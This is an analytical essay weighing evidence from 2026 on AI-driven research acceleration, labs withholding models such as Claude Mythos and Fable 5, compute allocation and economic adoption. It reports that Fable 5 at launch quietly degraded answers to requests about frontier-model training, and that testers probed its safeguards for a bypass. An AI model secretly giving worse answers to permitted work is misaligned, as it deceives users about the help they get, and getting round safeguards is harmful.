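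In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research work and that none of the work was fully autonomous. These figures are closer to what the two forecasts disagree about, because leading research involves more than writing its code. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating is risky, though, because none of the work was fully autonomous. If the last step to full autonomy is harder than the earlier ones, that difficulty won't show up in the rising share of work that Claude leads.

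OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set goals of an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. The ratio is relevant to the first goal because it measures how much OpenAI uses agents. It doesn't measure how much they achieve, since OpenAI could raise it by starting more agents on worse ideas.

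The figures measure such different things that they can all be accurate at once:

| Record | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's codebase, May 2026 | Over 80% | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic's codebase, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | Staff's estimates of their output with AI, compared with no AI |
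| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | Staff's estimates of how much faster AI makes their own work |
| Anthropic's research, September 2026 | 26% | Share of research work that Claude led |
| OpenAI | 3.1 | Agent-workdays per human workday |
| METR's assessment, October 2026 | About 2 times | Pace of model improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |

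### Why staff surveys are unreliable

The fourfold figure is the median answer in a survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the 4x figure would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay says this is very unlikely. An employee who finishes a script in a quarter of the time may honestly report a 4x gain without having thought about the meetings.

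By October, the average answer had risen to about twelve, but that figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR has surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work, but it has reason to distrust such self-reports, including those from its own survey. In its 2025 trial, open-source developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by 19%. The models are far better now, but that doesn't make people better at estimating how long a job would have taken without them. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months, so they would have to compare their current work with a fading memory of coding by hand.

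METR (2026) had already criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had used the survey to support its conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but thought Anthropic hadn't shown it.

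So survey answers can be too high or too low, and a lab can use the same kind of survey to show that AI helps enormously or that it isn't dangerous yet. The trend in the answers is somewhat more useful than their level. If people exaggerate by a constant factor, a rise from four to twelve still means that AI's help tripled. But people don't exaggerate by the same factor in a staff survey with a written question as they do in an emoji poll.

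### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the history of its pretraining loss in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A base model, before post-training, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the loss is low if it gave a high probability to the piece that actually came next. A loss of 1 means the model typically gave the right piece a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.9 means about 41%.

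OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own code. Memorisation is unlikely to inflate the result, since the code isn't on the internet. The measure also doesn't depend on staff opinions or anyone's choice of benchmarks.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training compute and its loss. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, and therefore a smaller amount each time. A lab that scales up steadily should therefore see its loss fall more and more slowly.

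Something other than steady scaling must have changed, such as better algorithms, better data or a sudden increase in compute. The record doesn't show which, or whether AI found the improvements. OpenAI wrote in its post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it had in mathematics, but that prediction doesn't explain the earlier change.

The sevenfold speedup also doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster at research, because a small drop in loss might bring a large gain in ability or hardly any, and code is only one kind of text. But OpenAI's record makes it less likely that the acceleration METR found is just a quirk of Anthropic's benchmarks, since progress at both labs sped up at around the same time on unrelated measures.

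### Delegated work and faster progress

In September 2026, Narayanan responded to reports of automated AI research by pointing out that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating the research process, and that neither is the same as speeding up progress.

Anthropic's 26% illustrates the difference. If the research that Claude leads took no human time and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads the projects that matter least.

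Two months later, METR published an assessment of whether progress had sped up, the last of Narayanan's distinctions. It found that progress probably had, at least as measured by benchmarks. Narayanan is still right that Anthropic hasn't automated the process, since METR and Anthropic both say that people remain essential to it. But he can no longer rely much on the absence of measured acceleration. He would now do better to argue that the benchmarks leave out much of what would count as progress, or that the acceleration won't continue.

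Cotra draws almost the opposite lesson and considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She thinks people tend to underrate a doubling because it sounds modest, even though producing one may take something like a tenfold labour uplift.

Lifland and colleagues compare METR's figures with their own story, *AI 2027*. If 80% of a doubling comes from AI, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8), which they say puts Anthropic five months ahead of the story's OpenBrain.

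The comparison depends on METR's choices. Starting from the estimate of 1.4 with all developers included, the same calculation has AI as a whole improving about 1.3 times as fast. OpenBrain's multiplier of 2, which it reaches before Agent-2 arrives, gives about 1.5, so on the lower estimate Anthropic would be slightly behind the story. Cotra and the AI Futures team have good reason to take the higher figure seriously, since METR settled on about two with access to evidence they didn't have, but they are relying on the part of the assessment that nobody can check.

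Before the assessment, many close observers had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A result that surprises well-informed people deserves more weight than one everybody hoped to find, but such a result also most needs repeating at another lab.

### Records that labs could keep

Without revealing their methods, labs could make this easier to settle by publishing each model's scores on a fixed set of tests and the date on which most employees got access to it, including for models they never release. Outsiders could then look for acceleration without waiting for a public release or an invitation from the lab.

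Labs could also record how researchers spend their time. If AI has taken over the coding, they should spend more of the day choosing experiments and checking results. If those hours then shrink as well, AI is probably taking over judgment, which would be much better evidence for *AI 2027* than another rise in the share of code AI writes. Labs could also record how they split research spending between salaries and compute. A lab that was replacing researchers would spend a growing share on running agents, though that share would also grow if chips became more expensive.

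Surveys would be more useful with larger samples and finer answer options, as METR recommended to Anthropic. A trial that gave some teams the new model and others the old one would be better still, because it wouldn't rely on people's guesses.

Some of these records would also show whether safety research is keeping up with research on making models more capable. AI might speed up capability research much more than work on controlling models, because a higher score is easier to recognise than a safer model. The check that Anthropic withdrew, on how it divides its compute between the two, would have provided some of this information.

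## How long labs withhold models and how soon others catch up

Anthropic's models appear to be improving about twice as fast as before, but that pace doesn't determine who gets to use them. A lab can sell each new model promptly or keep it for its own researchers. Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, but they often can't tell how long the lab's staff had already been using it.

### The release record

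The table covers leading models of 2025 and 2026, with GPT-4 as an older comparison. The wait starts on the earliest date when the lab clearly had a working model.

| Model | Working inside the lab | Selected outsiders | General release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training finished | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's o3 | By 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its scores | Safety testers; a version in the Deep Research product from February 2025 | 16 April 2025 | At least 4 months |
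| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Never; Fable 5, of the same class, on 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Before release | – | 16 April 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (one model) | Before release | Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026; unavailable from 12 June to 1 July | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Before release | Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Unknown |

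If *AI 2027* is right, labs should withhold models for longer as the models get better at research. The three waits we can measure got shorter, from seven months to four to three and a half. But three cases from two labs are weak evidence, and the labs chose which dates to publish. Models may also have improved as much during the shortest wait as during the longest. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old pace in early 2026, they made about seven months' worth of progress at the old pace in three and a half months.

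A lab can hold a model back for a long time for reasons other than using it for its own research. OpenAI said it spent the months before GPT-4's release on safety work and improvements, and GPT-4 would have been poor at AI research.

### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's system card (a lab's report on its tests of a model). Build Fast with AI reports that the public learned of the model on 26 March, when a misconfigured website system exposed internal documents. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and restricted it to selected organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model it wasn't putting on general sale.

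Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at hacking. In a month of tests, it had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, 99% of the flaws still needed fixing. If Anthropic had sold the model that week, attackers could have started looking for the flaws at the same time as the people who had to fix them. Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. Access grew from a small group to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

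Anthropic's security reason for withholding Mythos was probably genuine, whatever other reasons it had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, and some observers suspected that this was Anthropic's motive.

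During the fifteen weeks that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, ordinary customers got Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8, both less capable. Anthropic's own researchers had the better model throughout. Even if Anthropic had a good reason, it was hoarding in the sense that most outsiders had to use weaker models.

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, as the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, the restricted version, which Anthropic rated as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The two models differ in their safeguards. Separate AI systems check each request to Fable 5, and if it concerns hacking, or almost anything in biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

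According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards without finding one, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress. Anthropic said it had spent the months since April making the safeguards strong enough for a general release.

The public then had access to Fable 5 for three days. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order also covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying (statement quoted in Willison 2026). Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted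 the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a notice to Claude that Willison reproduced.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the lack of a set process for government approval matters more than the model's return. A lab that wants to sell a model may now have to wait for officials to approve it, so a long delay before a future release could reflect the government's wishes more than the lab's.

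### What Fable 5 wouldn't do for other AI developers

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5 from helping people build frontier models. The restriction applied to requests about pre-training systems, spreading a training run across many chips, and designing AI chips. At launch, Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic secretly made the answers worse, for example by changing the user's prompt.

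The original system card, which Willison quoted, justified this by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Developers were furious. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Within two days, Anthropic changed the policy so that these requests also went openly to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

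Fable 5 is close to a version of Mythos that can't hack but is just as good at research, which supports Anthropic's claim that its motive was security. Outsiders could use it for a lot of AI research, such as speeding up fine-tuning scripts in METR's pilot. But for the work that goes into a frontier model, they got Opus 4.8 while Anthropic's staff could use Mythos 5, so the release lag continued in that narrow area after 9 June.

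In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers who might build equally risky models without equally good safeguards. Understanding AI suspected Anthropic feared that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, compared the policy to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write competing software.

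A safety-minded lab or a purely competitive one could have adopted this rule, so the rule alone doesn't show the motive. Anthropic also said it was concerned about the overall pace of AI development, but its own use of Mythos 5 also adds to that pace.

The rule probably did little to slow OpenAI or Google, which have strong coding models of their own. It would matter more to a start-up or smaller lab that has to buy its research agents. If other leading labs adopted similar rules, the leaders might stay close together while everyone else fell further behind.

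### Agent-2, Agent-3 and Mythos

OpenBrain also gives hacking as its reason for withholding Agent-2, but it doesn't offer the model to several hundred defenders or publish a long document about it. Mythos Preview's fifteen-week wait was almost as long as the public's wait for Agent-3-mini, but Fable 5, unlike Agent-3-mini, was a full-strength model for most purposes.

The better comparison may be with Agent-1, which OpenBrain sells after a few months. OpenBrain stops selling its best model only with Agent-2, which speeds up research much more. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 did not seem close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. So the release of Fable 5 fits *AI 2027* as well as it fits *AI as Normal Technology*. A model that could do most of a lab's research would be a more telling case, but no lab has yet had to decide whether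 to sell one.

### Access to models that aren't for sale

Some outsiders can use models that the public can't. In early November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

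Google DeepMind instead shared results, in two number theory papers posted on 2 December. One proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. A team of agents did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Other mathematicians can build on the theorem but can't use the same system on their own problems.

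These arrangements give some people the benefits of a withheld model, but the lab chooses who they are. A lab could let hundreds of mathematicians and security firms use its best agent and still refuse every company that trains frontier models. It would appear to share the agent widely while keeping its advantage in AI research.

### Reasons to keep the best model

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from Apollo Research, a group that studies AI deception, argues that labs will want to withhold models. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at an AI company, so a model that can do their job is worth more to its maker than one that answers customers' questions. The first company to get such a model can use it to build a better one and pull further ahead. Companies might then cut back outside access to gain an advantage over their competitors, and some models might never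 be used outside the company that made them.

The argument depends on research gains compounding quickly, because otherwise being first isn't worth much. It also depends on the lab having a reason not to sell the model while using it. Two plausible reasons are that customers would help rivals catch up and that serving customers takes chips.

Rivals can learn from a commercially available model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. For example, a lab could send a strong model a million programming problems, save its solutions, and train a cheaper model to produce similar ones. Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to do this to Claude. Fable 5's safeguards therefore pass requests that look like distillation to Opus 4.8. A rival could spread its requests across many accounts to avoid detection, so keeping a model private is still the surest protection.

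The chip shortage affected how Anthropic released Fable 5. Customers who paid by use had unrestricted access, but Anthropic planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity. Fable 5 cost less than half as much per unit of use as Mythos Preview, which suggests that Anthropic had also found a cheaper way to run a model of this class. OpenBrain responds to the same shortage by selling Agent-3-mini. Both labs could ration their models without withholding them completely.

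### Reasons to sell it

Todd briefly states the opposite case in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026): "More revenue also means more money for compute, which keeps the flywheel going." Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, roughly Todd's figure for an H100, and customers pay $5 for what it produces in that hour. The remaining $3 is enough to rent the chip for another hour and a half of research.

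*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2027. Investors who buy shares in Anthropic's planned offering would probably be unhappy if the company didn't sell its best product.

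Customers have so far paid for a growing share of AI development. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the frontier labs, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year, mostly because of Anthropic. A lab growing that fast gives up a lot of revenue by delaying a model's release even a few months.

Money helps research only if the lab can use it to get more chips. Todd noted that the price of compute had risen 30% in four months, after previously falling about 30% a year. If chips become so scarce that a lab can't rent more at a reasonable price, each hour of compute used to serve customers is an hour lost to research, and withholding models looks better.

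A lab therefore gains most from withholding a model when no rival sells one as good, its investors can wait, and a few more chips would speed up its research a lot.

### Where the chips go

The share of computing power that a lab uses to serve customers would be one of the best measures of hoarding, but labs rarely publish it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on computing to serve users. Users' share was a little under 30%, close to Dean's estimate of 33% for a leading company that year. OpenAI wasn't hoarding at the time, so a share that low doesn't prove that a lab is hoarding.

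Given this split, a lab that dropped all its customers would increase its research compute by 40%, from $5 billion to $7 billion. With the same researchers, algorithms would then improve about 18% faster under the square-root rule from the growth models (√1.4 ≈ 1.18). Even if progress depended only on compute, it would be just 40% faster, a small gain for giving up all revenue. OpenBrain would gain even less, since its customers use only 13% of its chips by late 2027, and moving those chips to research would speed up algorithmic progress by about 7%.

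A shortage of chips is a good reason for a lab to sell a cheaper model or raise prices, but a weak reason to sell nothing. If a rich lab stops selling its best research agent but keeps selling others, it is more likely trying to keep that agent from rivals or criminals.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that labs report how they allocate compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee the agents. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures about its own computing. Safety work used about 6% of its research compute in the week of 13–20 July, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

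Both percentages are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much went to customers. The 12% isn't directly comparable to the 6% that OpenBrain uses to run its automated researchers, because OpenBrain's figure is a share of all its compute. The comparison also depends on whether Anthropic's figure covers only the agents or also the experiments they start. Trends in either number would be more useful than figures for one week in July.

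Outsiders may find compute easier to check than most of what labs report. Anthropic called it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). A data centre is hard to hide, but an inspector would still need the lab's records to know what its chips were doing.

The labs' share of the world's chips also affects whether one of them could get far ahead of the others. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 7–10% each on average. That average is about half the share Dean expected a leading company to have two years later. A company with the share Dean expected could use more computing power than most challengers, but at the end of 2025 one of these three labs could have been very far ahead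 of the other two only if they had almost none of the combined share.

### How far behind the rivals are

When Fable 5 came out in June, the independent tester Artificial Analysis put it four points ahead of the next-best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.2 at 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026) and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. Meta was 21 points behind despite having plenty of money and chips.

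OpenAI was much closer. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to two November posts by Mowshowitz. But Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If changing the setup can change who is ahead, neither company has the kind of lead that OpenBrain has.

Whether a lab appears to have a lead can depend on the index used. On Anthropic's capabilities index, Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two months. On Epoch AI's version, outside estimates put it roughly on the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics counts for more at the high end of Epoch AI's. The index with more coding tasks is more relevant to hoarding, because coding is the work a research agent does.

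Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they took about three months on average to match the best closed models on its index, and at the end of 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind. Benchmarks probably understate the gap, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers can do well on familiar tests and still fail at longer or less familiar tasks. But if a lab withholds a model for fifteen weeks and a free equivalent appears a few months later, the lab has exclusive use of that level of ability for well under a year.

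Results in mathematics suggest that the leading labs are closer still. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Less than two weeks later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

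The release dates overstate how close the labs were. A company with a nearly finished proof has a strong reason to publish when it hears that a rival is about to, so two proofs published on the same day could come from discoveries made weeks apart. Ties are also more memorable than solo results, such as OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. Still, if one lab were a year ahead, the two would be unlikely to solve such hard problems in the same month. The cryptography result is especially useful because it concerns models that the public can't test.

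This evidence fits *AI as Normal Technology* and Lifland's revised expectation of a close race better than it fits the single leader in *AI 2027*. One lab could still take the lead later if research becomes fast enough for a small head start to matter.

### How ideas and models get out

Competitors catch up partly because they work on the same problems with similar tools and because secrets leak. People take ideas with them when they change jobs, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. A contract can stop employees from taking files, but they will still remember which approaches failed.

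Sometimes a rival can catch up knowing only that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first "thinking" model, and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek also published its method, which other developers could copy.

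Distillation copies what a model does without revealing how its maker trained it. It requires the model's answers, so copying can't really begin until the lab lets someone use the model. The lab might therefore measure its rivals' catch-up lag from the release. Answers that customers publish online can also end up in a competitor's training data, even if nobody set out to copy them.

Models can be stolen before they are released. In its system card, Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritizing this. A similar theft happens to Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

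Withholding a model therefore protects well against distillation, but hardly at all against theft or departing staff. A lab that wants to protect its lead also has to hide its methods, and Anthropic gave this reason for redacting much of what METR had found. The ideas behind a model may leak over months, but a rival that steals the weights gets the whole model at once. The rival would still need enough chips to run thousands of copies and a way to make the next version.

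### What outside data miss

Measures of catch-up based on public models count from a model's release, so they leave out the time when only the lab's staff had it. If the public gets a lab's best model fifteen weeks after the staff do, and an open-weight model matches it six months later, the open-weight model is more than nine months behind the lab. Comparisons between two labs can overstate or understate the gap, because the rival may also have a better model that it hasn't released.

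When a lab's release lag grows, its progress looks slower to outsiders than it is. With a constant lag, they see the true trend a few months late. Suppose a lab's lag rises from one month to four over a year. During those twelve months, outsiders see only nine months' worth of progress, so the lab's pace looks 25% slower than it is. If the true pace had doubled, it would appear to have risen by only 50%. When the lab released its backlog, the public would see a sudden jump.

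A lab that withheld its models because they sped up its research would also hide some of the evidence of that acceleration. Someone who looked only at public models might conclude that research was speeding up a little and that rivals were keeping up well. If labs published when their staff got each model, outsiders could correct much of this error.

Labs can also get more out of a model than outside users can because they have more computing power to run it. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. A graduate student who gets a model on the same day as a lab can ask it for a proof, while the lab can run thousands of copies on the same problem for a week.

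## Adoption and output in the wider economy

The adoption lag begins when a lab releases a model. Four measures of it are easy to confuse: how many people have tried AI, how much they use it, how much customers spend on it, and whether anyone produces more as a result. By late 2026, three in four American adults had used generative AI, yet in a large survey published early that year, nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity or employment at their firms.

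### How many people use AI

According to Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, the share of American adults who have ever used generative AI rose from 45% to 75% in two years, and 30% now use it every day. These figures come from a trade association for the technology industry. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on nine national surveys of people aged 18 to 64, gives somewhat lower ones. The table combines its latest results with earlier ones that Quality Digest reported from the same survey:

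| | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33.3% | 37.4% | 40.5% |

Growth slowed in the second year on both measures. Some slowing is inevitable once most people use a technology, but most people still don't use AI at work.

Comparing the same month in different years is safer because the results fluctuate between surveys. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported that 45.2% of workers said they used it in May, almost five points above the August figure. Summer holidays might explain the drop, or the August survey might have reached different kinds of workers.

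Surveys find a much lower rate of AI use among firms than among workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve note comparing three surveys, which found that 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used it for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it.

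These numbers can all be right. A town's only employers might be nine two-person shops and a hospital with 82 staff. If only the hospital has adopted AI, and 20 of its staff use it, then 10% of the town's employers use AI, 20% of its workers do, and 82% of its workers have an employer that does. Large firms also adopt AI more often in the real economy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that the share was 32% when weighted by employment.

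The Census survey question also changed in November 2025, as the Federal Reserve (2026) points out. The old question was whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and the new one is whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only for its tax letters could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so comparing 2026 with early 2025 exaggerates the growth in AI use.

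Firms have become good at predicting their own adoption of AI. In late 2025, just over 20% of them expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. Better models were released in those months, but they didn't make firms adopt AI much faster than they had expected.

### How much they use it

In August 2026, American workers used generative AI during 5.3% of their working hours. This is above the 0.5–3.5% range from 2024 that Narayanan and Kapoor cited, but still small. Among the 40.5% of workers who use AI at work, use averages about five hours of a 40-hour week.

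The estimate is rough. The survey asks people how many days they used AI and for how long, with answers such as "1 to 4 hours". According to FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, the published figure is the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals that fit the answers.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption at work as "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Many employees use AI only occasionally. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study with Gallup in which 28% of American employees used AI at least weekly.

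Workers say AI saves them 2.1% of all working hours, or about 24 minutes for each hour they spend using it. These figures rely on workers estimating how much longer the same work would have taken without AI, which developers in METR's 2025 trial did badly. Even if the estimate is right, output rises only if people do something useful with the saved time.

### How much customers spend

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of users. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. The share of American workers using AI rose by about three percentage points in that time. Most of Anthropic's growth must therefore have come from something other than new American users at work, such as heavier use, foreign customers, or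 customers who left a competitor.

Anthropic's share filing also supports its earlier revenue announcements, which some people doubted. Those announcements used an annual run rate, which is revenue over a recent short period scaled up to a year. In late May the company gave a run rate of $47 billion, or $11.75 billion a quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The filing reported second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion.

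Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, partly because lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Usage therefore grew faster than revenue.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, equal to about 0.2% of American GDP. That is about twelve times the rate of a year earlier, when it took in $1.4 billion in a quarter, but a firm can grow that fast while most workplaces hardly change. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers produced with the AI.

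### Twice the code at one company

Software should show gains in output first, because AI is strongest there and programmers adopted it early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase).

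By the tenth month, monthly pull requests per active developer at the company had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of co-workers in the same months. This gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the team didn't hit its target by splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, though that measure wouldn't detect code that works today but will be very hard to maintain in three years.

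The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review. The company responded by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools. Much of the world's important software is in old codebases, and in the company's code repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones.

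### Where the gain goes missing

A pull request isn't yet a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when far fewer people used such tools. The table shows output with all the AI tools together, compared with output without them:

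| Stage | What it counts | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Code that developers add or change | 17.3 times |
| Files | Separate files they work on | 3.9 times |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Changes they propose for the shared code | 2.5 times |
| Projects | Different projects they contribute to | 1.5 times |
| Releases | Finished versions for people to use | 1.3 times |

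Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The largest drop in the size of the increase comes at the first step, from lines of code to files. Some of that isn't a real loss, since AI agents often write longer code than they need to. The later drops are more informative, because somebody has to review the changes, fit them together, decide which projects deserve the effort, and judge when a version is good enough to publish.

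Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage of software development and the human work at the next, so one can hardly replace the other. By their estimates, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if people still did all the work after the code was written. Agents have already raised releases by more than that because they also help with later stages, for example by opening pull requests themselves.

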